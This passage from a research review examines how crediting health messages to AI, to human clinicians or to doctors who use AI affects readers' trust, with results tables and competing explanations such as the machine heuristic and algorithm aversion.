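At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who had read the "doctor" label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for the chatbot and 22.9% for the chatbot with a doctor's edits. Neither AI figure differed significantly from the doctor's. Although participants were less willing to follow advice labeled as a chatbot's, they were about as interested in trying the chatbot's platform as the doctor's. Saving a link takes one click and no commitment, so it is a better measure of curiosity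 than of trust.

Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice without a label, so the results cannot show which label caused the gap. Participants also judged advice meant for somebody else and could not ask their own questions or reply, so an anxious patient in a real exchange might react differently.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested whether describing a chatbot as a medical specialist makes people trust it more. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 American adults three written conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Each participant saw the same adviser in all three: a registered nurse called Nurse Dobson who answered through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

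| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the person take the advice? (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The advice ratings in the first two rows cover only the conversations about diet and chest pain. The human nurse did significantly better than both AI sources on every row. The two AI sources never differed significantly, so describing one as an "AI nurse" did not measurably increase its credibility. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people already see ChatGPT as broadly competent, or that its familiarity made up for its lack of medical training. Each participant also saw only one source, and someone comparing a medical AI with a general one side by side might well prefer the medical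 one.

The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of a little over 1 for credibility, so the human nurse's lead is a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, close to what Reis and colleagues found for doctors. The human nurse's lead over the AI nurse was larger in ratings of the source itself, at 0.58 for competence and 0.50 for benevolence. Viewers of the tobacco video with an AI narrator also marked down the speaker more than the message. On the benevolence scale, participants rated whether the source was trustworthy, unbiased, and likely to tell the whole story and to separate fact from fiction. By the definitions used for source credibility, the scale mostly measures trustworthiness rather than goodwill.

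#### Advice that sounds wrong

Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice was expected or surprising, and considered both kinds accurate. For a person trying to lower their cholesterol, the expected advice was to cut saturated fat, and the surprising advice endorsed full-fat dairy along with fewer carbohydrates. For a person with chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the surprising advice was to manage acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

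Participants rated the expected advice 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12. This gap of 0.34 points was similar whoever gave the advice, but it was larger for chest pain (0.48) than for diet (0.20). It was about as large as the gap between the human nurse and the AI sources, and whether the advice was expected and who gave it each accounted for about 3% of the variance in credibility. For ratings of whether the person should take the advice, expectedness accounted for 5% of the variance and the source for 1%.

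Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of a message may matter more than its label. Their results support this for the texts they used, but the gap between the two would have been smaller with milder advice and larger with stranger advice. The chest pain result also has a sensible explanation. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes an evening, while wrongly staying home can be fatal, so a careful reader might want more proof before believing the reassuring answer.

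The remaining conversation was about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, and the researchers wrote neutral, conservative and liberal versions of it. Participants again found the human nurse more credible than the AI sources. They rated the conservative version (3.06) below the neutral one (3.42). They did not see the AI sources as less politically biased than the nurse. The researchers had predicted that they would, on the theory that people expect machines to be objective. The typical participant saw no political bias in any version, which left little room for the AI sources to seem less biased.

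#### People who are skeptical of medicine

Participants also rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", which measured their skepticism of medicine. More skeptical participants found the AI nurse more competent (r = 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1), though the two measures shared only about 3% of their variance. Skepticism had no significant relationship with the perceived competence of the human nurse (r = −0.08) or ChatGPT (r = −0.04), but more skeptical participants found the human nurse somewhat less benevolent (r = −0.13).

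More skeptical people rated the two nurses' competence more similarly, but even strong skeptics did not rate the AI nurse above the human one. If the relationships are straight lines, someone one standard deviation more skeptical than average would rate the AI nurse's competence at about 5.1 and the human nurse's at about 5.5. At two standard deviations, a level only a few people in a hundred reach, the ratings would be about 5.3 and 5.4.

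Landrum and colleagues propose that the AI nurse appeals to skeptics because it seems to have medical expertise but is outside the medical establishment. ChatGPT is also outside it, but doesn't suggest medical training. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and the analysis of skepticism was exploratory. Researchers would need to run a new experiment and predict the difference between the two AI sources in advance.

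#### What happens when researchers drop people who forget the source

Partway through the survey, Landrum and colleagues asked participants to identify the source. They immediately dropped anyone who got it wrong, deleted their data, and did not report how many people they removed. This could affect the results.

The findings describe only people who noticed the source. In the German nutrition experiment by König and colleagues, fewer than half of the people who got an AI label later recalled that the text had named an author. If half of an audience overlooks the label and reacts as though a nurse had written the advice, a penalty of 0.40 points averages 0.20 across the whole audience.

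Dropping people after random assignment can also make the groups differ in more than what they read, if different kinds of people are dropped from the AI group and the nurse group. Suppose some participants liked the advice credited to ChatGPT so much that they later remembered it as coming from a nurse. Dropping them would remove the highest ratings from the ChatGPT group and make the label look more harmful than it was. The final groups had 487, 527 and 488 people, which makes a large difference in losses unlikely. But groups of similar size can still contain different kinds of people, and nobody can check because the data were deleted.

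The first experiment by Reis and colleagues excluded only people who did not finish, and it still found a gap of 0.28 in reliability ratings. The lower ratings for AI advice therefore do not depend on excluding people who misremembered the source. The second experiment did exclude the 137 people who named the wrong source at the end, about 9% of those who started.

### Separating the writer from the name

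Experiments that credit the same text to different authors can measure the effect of the author label, but not how large it is compared with the effect of the writing. Comparing the two requires texts written by people and by AI, each shown under both labels. Karinshak and colleagues did this with vaccine messages, and Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) did it with answers to patients in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*

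Researchers took 65 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people post medical questions. An earlier team led by John Ayers had collected physicians' replies and asked ChatGPT the same questions. In one question, a 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspects a narrowing of the aorta has read that the average life expectancy without treatment in infancy is 35. The physician explains that the figure describes people who never get treated, and promises that the patient will not suddenly drop dead. ChatGPT begins by saying it is sorry and the anxiety is understandable, then explains the condition and its treatment and suggests a mental health professional, but does not mention the figure of 35.

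Each of the 1,454 American participants in the analysis imagined being the patient, read one question and one reply, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly varied which reply each participant saw and whether they credited it to a chatbot or a physician.

| Rating | ChatGPT's reply, credited to a physician | ChatGPT's reply, credited to a chatbot | Physician's reply, credited to a physician | Physician's reply, credited to a chatbot |
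|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Quality of information | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Would like a doctor to reply like this | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| How good the reply was | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 |

Averaging across the design separates the two influences. For empathy:

effect of the name = [(3.65 − 3.30) + (2.58 − 2.33)] / 2 = 0.30

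effect of the writing = [(3.65 − 2.58) + (3.30 − 2.33)] / 2 = 1.02

The writing therefore mattered more than three times as much as the name. For trust, the name changed ratings by 0.36 points and the writing by 0.82. Even when the replies were correctly labeled, participants found ChatGPT's more empathic (3.30 against 2.58) and trusted them more (3.58 against 3.12). With correctly labeled vaccine messages, the human author had come out ahead.

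In Ruben and colleagues' study, the stated author had about the same effect on a reply whoever had actually written it, with no statistical interaction between the true and stated author, as expected of a source effect. Karinshak and colleagues had found an AI penalty only for messages that GPT-3 had written, but Ruben and colleagues' results make it more likely that chance or the quirks of GPT-3's prose produced that pattern.

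The estimated effect of the named author is less reliable than the estimated effect of the writing itself, because the study excluded many participants. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept those who passed an attention check, correctly recalled the stated author and summarized the patient's question accurately. That left 978 people who saw a physician's name and 476 who saw a chatbot's. If the researchers assigned people evenly, they kept about 79% of the "physician" readers but only 38% of the "chatbot" readers. Participants knew that the questions came from a forum called AskDocs, so many may have assumed that a doctor had answered, whatever the label said. Those who did remember a chatbot may have been unusually attentive or had stronger feelings about AI.

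The published effect sizes are very large, but they are also hard to compare with those of other experiments because they appear to come from the average rating for each question instead of individual people's ratings. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, so any difference looks larger relative to the variation that remains.

#### Why the chatbot's replies did better

To find out what readers liked, 11 research assistants scored the replies on 13 features without knowing who had written them, using a three-point scale from "not present" to "very present". ChatGPT's replies scored higher for validating the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19), showing signs of listening to the particular person (2.41 against 1.56) and encouraging follow-up (2.71 against 1.61). The physicians' replies seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). The two sets of replies used equal amounts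 of medical jargon.

The physicians were at a disadvantage because they were answering strangers for free on a public forum, with no continuing responsibility for them. Ruben and colleagues warn that these answers are probably a poor guide to how doctors write to their own patients. ChatGPT also benefited from writing longer answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of such comparisons, notes that people often judged the models' answers more complete and informative, but that the models tended to write more. Physicians matched or beat the models on some specialized questions, including in studies of autism and inflammatory bowel disease.

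Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize comparisons of chatbot and clinician replies in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*. In Ayers's original comparison of replies to 195 questions, health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. A later systematic review found 15 such comparisons, and the 13 that it could pool favored AI on perceived empathy. Most used only text, and many relied on stand-ins for patients and on unvalidated rating scales.

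#### The same kind words from a person or a machine

Rubin and colleagues, a different team from Ruben's, tested how the credited author alone affects readers' judgments. According to Han and colleagues, they ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants read identical AI-generated responses, believing that either a human or an AI had written them. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive when they credited them to a human. The studies do not compare AI's writing with people's, because AI wrote every response.

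Ruben and colleagues describe 2024 work by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people who received an AI's response felt more "heard" than people who received a human's, as long as they did not know who had written it. When they knew, those with an AI's response felt less heard than those with a human's.

Rubin's studies concern emotional support, and Han and colleagues advise caution in applying them to medical care. A message to a grieving friend is almost entirely an expression of care, whereas advice about reflux can be useful even to someone who finds it cold. In Ruben's experiment, the gap for ChatGPT's replies was smaller for quality of information (0.25 points) than for empathy (0.35 points). This may reflect the same difference, but both gaps are averages over the same small set of readers and could easily change in a new sample.

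### Doctors who say they use AI

AI can also affect the credibility of a human source when AI has written none of the message. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors in January 2025. One group saw an advertisement with no mention of AI. The other groups saw the same advertisement with a statement that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor on five-point scales.

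| Rating | AI not mentioned | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

For all three uses of AI, every rating was significantly lower than for a doctor whose advertisement did not mention AI. The gaps ranged from d = 0.16, for the competence of a doctor who uses AI for administration, to d = 0.41, for willingness to see a doctor who uses it for treatment. The three uses did not differ significantly on any rating.

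Surprisingly, mentioning that a doctor used AI for administrative tasks lowered the doctor's perceived competence slightly and trustworthiness more clearly, even though software that books appointments has no bearing on whether a doctor can recognize pneumonia. Participants may have inferred something about the doctor's character or priorities, for example that this doctor prefers efficiency to spending time with patients. Reis and colleagues suggest possible worries including too much reliance on AI, less contact with the doctor, data protection and higher costs.

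This experiment had the baseline that the earlier work on advice lacked, so the lower ratings do come from mentioning AI. But some of the drop may not be specific to AI. No group saw a doctor who advertised another technology, such as a new scanner or an online booking system, and people may dislike doctors who advertise their tools.

*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* makes a closer comparison, between a doctor who uses AI and a doctor who uses another form of decision support. Across scenarios that included sepsis, heart failure, depression and colon cancer, participants had lower odds of being likely, rather than unlikely, to act on the recommendation when AI had supported the doctor (odds ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99). For example, if 60 of every 100 people who had made up their minds would act on the advice of a doctor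 with the other support, about 56 would do so with AI support. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that earlier studies of doctors who use AI had inconsistent results. In some experiments, people trusted and accepted a doctor's decisions equally with and without AI support. In others, they saw a doctor who disclosed using AI as less competent, empathic or trustworthy. Surveys and interviews suggest that many patients are willing to accept AI in a supporting role. People who approve of AI support in general may still rate a particular doctor lower for mentioning it, much as people in Eysenbach and Köhler's focus groups considered a website's source important but didn't look it up while searching.

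### A second opinion from AI

A second opinion from AI can raise or lower a doctor's credibility, depending on whether it agrees with the doctor. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, describes an experiment in which Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues gave 135 American adults a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex". Dr. Alex was a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to play a human doctor, so that every participant would have a similar doctor with the same manner. It used techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior, and concluded that this therapy would suit the participant. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

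When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and were more likely to think the doctor lazy. Disagreement created more uncertainty among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, a belief that is part of the machine heuristic.

Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex humanlike, which more than half did. This restriction is harder to interpret than the effects themselves because the researchers randomly assigned agreement and disagreement, but not how human the doctor seemed. People who found Dr. Alex humanlike may also have paid more attention or enjoyed the session more. With about 67 people in each half of the sample, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.5 or more, and looking for different effects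 in smaller subgroups makes chance findings more likely.

Participants unexpectedly saw the doctor as lazy, even though asking for a second opinion takes extra work. They may have thought that the doctor should have noticed the problem without help. Sundar suggests that doctors point out a disagreement with the AI system and explain it. For example, the system might have learned mostly from white Western patients, so its advice does not suit a patient from another background. Chen suggests a gentler wording, in which the doctor says that one of the tools has raised some points worth exploring together. Another experiment would have to test whether either approach restores trust.

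Patients also bring AI assessments to their doctors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that people whose AI assessments matched their doctor's judgement tended to trust the doctor more, and often treated the match as independent confirmation. When the two disagreed, which was uncommon, people rarely sided with the AI. Most asked the doctor to explain, reinterpreted the AI's answer in light of what the doctor had said, or saw another doctor.

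These patients reported their own experiences and were not randomly assigned an AI that agreed with their doctor, so those who already trusted their doctor may have been more likely to notice or remember agreement. The pattern for agreement is still the same as in the experiment with Dr. Alex. The difference after disagreement may arise because patients who know their doctor have other evidence about whether the doctor is lazy, while participants in the experiment had met Dr. Alex only minutes earlier.

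### Doctors as the audience

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the advice came from AI or from a specialist. Adopting a recommendation is closer to a clinical decision than rating its credibility is.

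Dual-process models offer one reason why doctors might respond differently from patients. A professor of internal medicine can usually tell whether a treatment plan makes sense without knowing who wrote it, while patients in the experiments on personal advice were much less able to judge the advice by its content.

Doctors are also used to working with AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians said they used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care. However, four in ten were equally excited and concerned about AI, and their greatest concerns were patient privacy and the patient-physician relationship.

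The faculty's equal ratings are strong evidence only if the sample was large, and they may not extend to weaker answers than those they saw. In a small study that Ruben and colleagues describe, 17 rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as physicians' answers for completeness, readability and overall preference. Four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's answers lower on all three.

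## Why does crediting AI change the judgement?

Telling people that AI wrote a health message usually lowers their rating of the message, its source or both, but most label experiments can't show why. Readers who see "written by ChatGPT" might conclude that a machine chose the words, that no doctor checked the message, that nobody in particular wants anything from them, or that the author isn't an expert. Researchers have based different explanations on these conclusions, and the explanations make different predictions.

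| Explanation | What readers conclude from the label | Where the label should do most harm | What should reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine heuristic | Machines are precise and objective, but cold | Personal and emotional topics (it may help on factual or disputed ones) | A strong belief in machine objectivity |
| Algorithm aversion | A machine will treat me as an average case | Advice about the reader's own case | Personalization, or proof that the machine performs better |
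| Lack of intention | The speaker has no goals of its own | Messages about why to act | Keeping to how to act, or making the AI more humanlike |
| Inference about production | A machine did all the work and nobody checked it | Labels that explain nothing | Describing what the humans did |
| Plain source credibility | The source is less expert, trustworthy or caring | Comparisons with a highly credible human | Anything that raises ratings of the source |

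More than one of these explanations may be right. All five are consistent with a small average penalty, so the evidence that helps tell them apart comes from experiments in which the penalty grew, shrank or disappeared.

### Machines as objective or cold

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people apply their general beliefs about machines to a message credited to one. It grew out of Sundar's MAIN model. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) tested it by having 160 people use a chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. The agent, which was a machine for some participants and a human for others, ended by asking for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, people who did not believe machines were superior were equally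 willing to give them to either agent.

A shortcut theory predicts this pattern, because the machine agent made a difference only for people who already held the belief it was supposed to bring to mind. However, the researchers measured that belief instead of assigning it, and participants reported only what they intended to do. The task also depends on a different quality from those that matter in medicine, since someone sharing a credit card number needs a source that will not steal or gossip, while someone asking about statins needs one that knows the answer.

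The heuristic can also be negative. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) studied how people judge automated content moderation, in which software decides which posts to remove. Some users thought machines were more accurate than people, while others thought machines were incapable of nuanced judgement. Users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people skeptical of medicine likewise found an "AI nurse" slightly more competent than other participants did.

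If a theory has a positive and a negative version, researchers can use it to explain any result after the fact, unless they measure in advance which version each person holds. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale for this purpose from three surveys with 1,129 people in total. They also identified six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Some of these are positive and others negative, so when a health agency labels a text as AI-generated, one reader may think of it as fair and another as rigid.

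The prediction about topics has only mixed support. Most studies of automated journalism used subjects full of numbers, such as weather forecasts, earthquakes and financial reports, where machine precision should count for most. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reports that some of these studies found that readers thought the AI-written texts less credible, others found no difference, and others found the AI texts more credible or objective. A meta-analysis found that any differences were small. In Landrum and colleagues' health experiment, the AI sources did not seem less politically biased than the nurse.

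*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that fits the theory better. Human persuaders were more effective when they told stories, while people found AI persuaders more useful when they gave information. This suggests that how well AI does depends on the kind of message, perhaps more than on the subject.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

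Algorithm aversion is a preference for human over machine judgement even when the machine does as well or better. The name comes from a 2015 paper that found people less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a person's. A 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from humans, and called this algorithm appreciation.

The main evidence in medicine is *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), which found that people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider than from a comparable human one and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this to uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalized, when people were choosing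 for somebody else, or when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that the researchers had understated how much people care about performance. They reanalyzed three of the experiments, in which participants compared a human provider with either a computer or a second human. Answers ran from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference and higher numbers favoring the computer or second human. The table shows the average answers when participants compared the human with a computer that had a better record.

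| Decision | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Surgery to implant a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are reliably above 4, so people preferred the better computer to the worse human. They still favored a better provider less strongly when it was a computer than when it was a second human, and Pezzo and Beckstead do not dispute this.

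In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) deny having claimed that people always reject medical AI. They point to an experiment in which people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price, and they calculated from these choices how much people valued each feature. The average value of automation was −29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If this is the spread between participants and their preferences follow a bell curve, about 28% of them would have preferred the automated provider at the same price and accuracy, despite the average aversion.

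Despite their titles, the two sides agree that people will choose a machine over a human when they know the machine does better. This matters for health messages because readers can't tell from an AI label how often the system is right, so they have no record of good performance to weigh against their reluctance to rely on it.

Uniqueness neglect explains the penalty for crediting health messages to AI less well than it explains people's choice of provider. A flu leaflet is not tailored to each reader, whoever wrote it, but Beckmann and colleagues still found a penalty when they credited a general argument for flu vaccination to ChatGPT. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues on digital medical advice, participants judged answers to other people's questions, and a label saying that a doctor had revised the chatbot's answer did not help. Longoni and colleagues' results would suggest little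 or no penalty in either case. One difference may be that in their studies a human made the decision with the AI's support, while the doctor in the label only edited a chatbot's answer.

The theory's predictions may hold better for health text with a personal element. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in which disclosing AI authorship did almost no harm to messages tailored to the recipient's personality.

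Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they see algorithms as a "black box" and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. Most patients couldn't describe how their own doctor weighs a set of symptoms, but they feel as though they could.

#### When people prefer AI

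*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to reconcile the two literatures by proposing that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. It pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans when either one failed (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people prefer AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they prefer humans.

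The evidence for the two conditions is indirect. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personal treatment the context required, so the analysis does not use the original participants' beliefs. Coders who shared common attitudes toward AI may have given low capability ratings to the uses people dislike.

For health messages, the framework still makes a prediction that the other explanations do not. A general leaflet needs little personalization, so an AI label should count against it only as long as readers think experts write better leaflets. If readers come to think models write them better, the label should count in its favor. The label should still count against advice about one patient's chest pain, because most people want personal treatment there however capable they think the model is.

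### A speaker with no goals of its own

People may also react to an AI's apparent lack of purpose. Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, base the experiments described earlier on construal level, which is how abstractly people think about something. Thinking about why to do something is abstract, and thinking about how to do it is concrete. If an artificial agent seems to have no goals of its own, concrete advice should suit it better.

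In one experiment, participants browsed a website that featured either an artificial or a human doctor and gave either concrete or abstract arguments, and then said whether they intended to use sunscreen. Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* reports that concrete arguments were significantly more persuasive than abstract ones when they came from the artificial doctor, but that the type of argument made no difference when the doctor was human.

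A general dislike of AI does not easily explain this interaction, since dislike should have hurt both kinds of argument. The interaction does not show that the artificial doctor did better than the human one on practical advice, because the published summary compares arguments within each doctor. Most of the messages in labeling experiments, on vaccines and vaping, gave reasons to act, so the penalty for AI labels may apply mainly to that kind of message. An experiment could test this by labeling both "why to get the flu vaccine" and "how to book one" as AI-generated.

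According to UTS, the Sydney university where Kim works, giving an AI humanlike features or a human name made it more persuasive on questions of "why", but it also made people feel judged and disclose less about themselves. A clinic that wants frank answers about drinking or sexual health might therefore do better with a chatbot that is plainly a machine. Longoni and colleagues likewise suggest that many people may prefer an algorithm when seeking tests or treatment for a stigmatized condition.

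An AI with no goals of its own can still serve a person or organization that has some. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this distinction with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Labeling the chatbot as AI did not make participants see it as more manipulative, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out a change of more than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Of the participants, 97.8% remembered the label. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade participants did reduce its persuasiveness. These results fit the older idea of reporting bias, since the words "AI-generated" give readers no reason to suspect it.

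### What readers think "AI-generated" means

A label can mislead readers about how a text was produced. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) examined this in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw a version by ChatGPT. Without a label, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's versions by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

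The "AI-generated" label had a similar effect on headlines that people had written, whether true or false, so quirks in the AI's prose cannot explain the penalty. Averaged over accuracy ratings and willingness to share, the label lowered responses about a third as much as labeling a headline "false" did. Readers evidently treated "AI-generated" as a mild warning.

The second experiment, in the United States and Britain, tested what readers had assumed "AI-generated" meant. Some participants read a definition of the term before rating the headlines. The table shows how ratings of labeled headlines differed from ratings of identical headlines without a label.

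| Explanation given to readers | Change on a six-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant (P = 0.91) |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant (P = 0.32) |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

Readers who got no explanation of AI's role reacted like those told that AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi described a limited role for AI, the penalty disappeared. They concluded that people assume full automation unless told otherwise.

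"Full automation" slightly overstates what people took the label to mean. When the researchers asked them directly, people agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7), but on balance they did not think it had chosen the topic (3.29). They seem to have pictured AI writing the text with some human involvement.

The definitions corrected an assumption about AI, but they also introduced a journalist who chose the topic and, in one version, wrote the article. The journalist's credibility could have removed the penalty even if readers had never assumed anything about automation. An experimenter could separate the two effects by describing a limited role for AI without mentioning a professional, or by naming a professional whom readers distrust.

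In Beckmann and colleagues' flu experiment, adding ChatGPT's name to that of Germany's vaccination committee removed most of the committee's advantage. Compared with no label, though, the joint credit lowered ratings by only 0.08 points for strength and 0.13 for correctness, roughly a third to a half of the drop from crediting ChatGPT alone. Altay and Gilardi also compared their labels with unlabeled headlines, and on that comparison the German result points the same way as theirs. An agency that discloses shared authorship may lose little of the trust that readers give an anonymous text, but most of the extra trust that its own name would have earned.

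The experiment with doctors' advertisements is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Ratings fell even when the advertisement stated that the doctor used AI for administration, which could hardly have suggested that a machine was practicing medicine.

### A less credible source

The simplest explanation is that source credibility works the same way for AI as for other sources. People rate AI lower than doctors, nurses and health agencies on expertise and trustworthiness, and a less credible source makes a message less convincing. On this view, "ChatGPT" under a vaccine text works like the name of a low-credibility magazine under an article on antihistamines in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

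The main evidence that source credibility explains the penalty for crediting AI is that the penalty depends on which human the AI is compared with. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments credited to humans, especially human experts. An aversion to machines could explain a gap with any human, but the wider gap with experts looks like ordinary source credibility.

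Crediting a human can also create part of the gap. In an advertising study described in the same survey, revealing who made each ad raised the perceived quality of the human-made ads, which narrowed the lead of the ChatGPT ads.

Source credibility also explains why evidence helps, since readers who doubt the author can still trust the references. Altay and Gilardi cite an American study in which readers found articles labeled as AI-generated less trustworthy, though not less accurate. The difference in trust was much smaller when the label came with a list of the sources the AI had used.

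Dual-process models predict that a weak source matters less when readers have strong arguments to weigh. In *AI Claims Authority*, Chen, Dai and Mou (2026) tested something close to this with corrections of misinformation about social and scientific topics. Each correction came from a human, an AI or the two together, and relied on either evidence or authority. The AI lost credibility when it relied on authority. Readers can judge trial results for themselves, but they have to trust the source when a correction offers only a line such as "experts confirm this is false".

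The result only partly supports the prediction, because Chen and colleagues varied the type of support a correction offered rather than the strength of its arguments or how hard people thought about them. They also found that the loss was smaller among people with stronger machine heuristic beliefs and among people with more authoritarian personalities. The finding about machine heuristic beliefs fits the machine heuristic better than plain credibility, unless those beliefs amount to thinking that machines are competent.

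Other evidence shows that people can think less of a source without thinking less of its message. In one study that Noels and colleagues review, revealing AI authorship made the adviser seem less competent, but people thought the advice was just as good and were as willing to use and share it. The tobacco video with an AI narrator produced the same pattern. These results are consistent with source credibility theory if the advice was easy to judge on its merits.

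Source credibility alone explains most of the results for static health texts with the fewest assumptions. It does not predict that an artificial doctor will do better with concrete arguments than with abstract ones when a human doctor does equally well with both. It also does not explain why people rate AI as less credible, though the other four explanations may partly do so. For example, a patient who fears that a machine will overlook their unusual history is in effect doubting its expertise about their case.

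### Which moderators hold up

A moderator is anything that makes an effect larger or smaller, such as the reader's age or the topic. Testing moderators could help tell the explanations apart, but few moderator findings have replicated.

General attitudes to AI have not been good at explaining why crediting it changes people's judgements. In Lim and Schmälzle's vaping experiment, wariness of AI changed the effect of labels in an unexpected direction, and in Beckmann and colleagues' flu experiment, trust in AI did not affect the penalty for crediting it. Specific beliefs about what machines are good at explained the effect better in the studies by Sundar and Kim and by Chen and colleagues. This is some reason to ask readers whether they think machines are accurate or fair instead of whether they like AI.

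Experience with AI has not made a consistent difference either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment on policy messages with 1,601 Americans, found that labels had no effect, whatever the reader's experience with AI, political party, education or age. Comparing countries, *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger aversion where education and internet use were high, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity led to acceptance. But Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has faded over two decades and is now close to zero for judgements of competence and performance. People may be changing their minds about what AI can do as it improves, more than getting used to it.

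Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worse to AI in transportation and public safety than in business and management. Whether topic also matters within health is unknown, because almost every experiment covered only one topic or a handful. The two meta-analyses conflict on physical form. In one, people reacted worst to robots, while in the other they preferred AI more strongly when it was a robot than when it was an algorithm.

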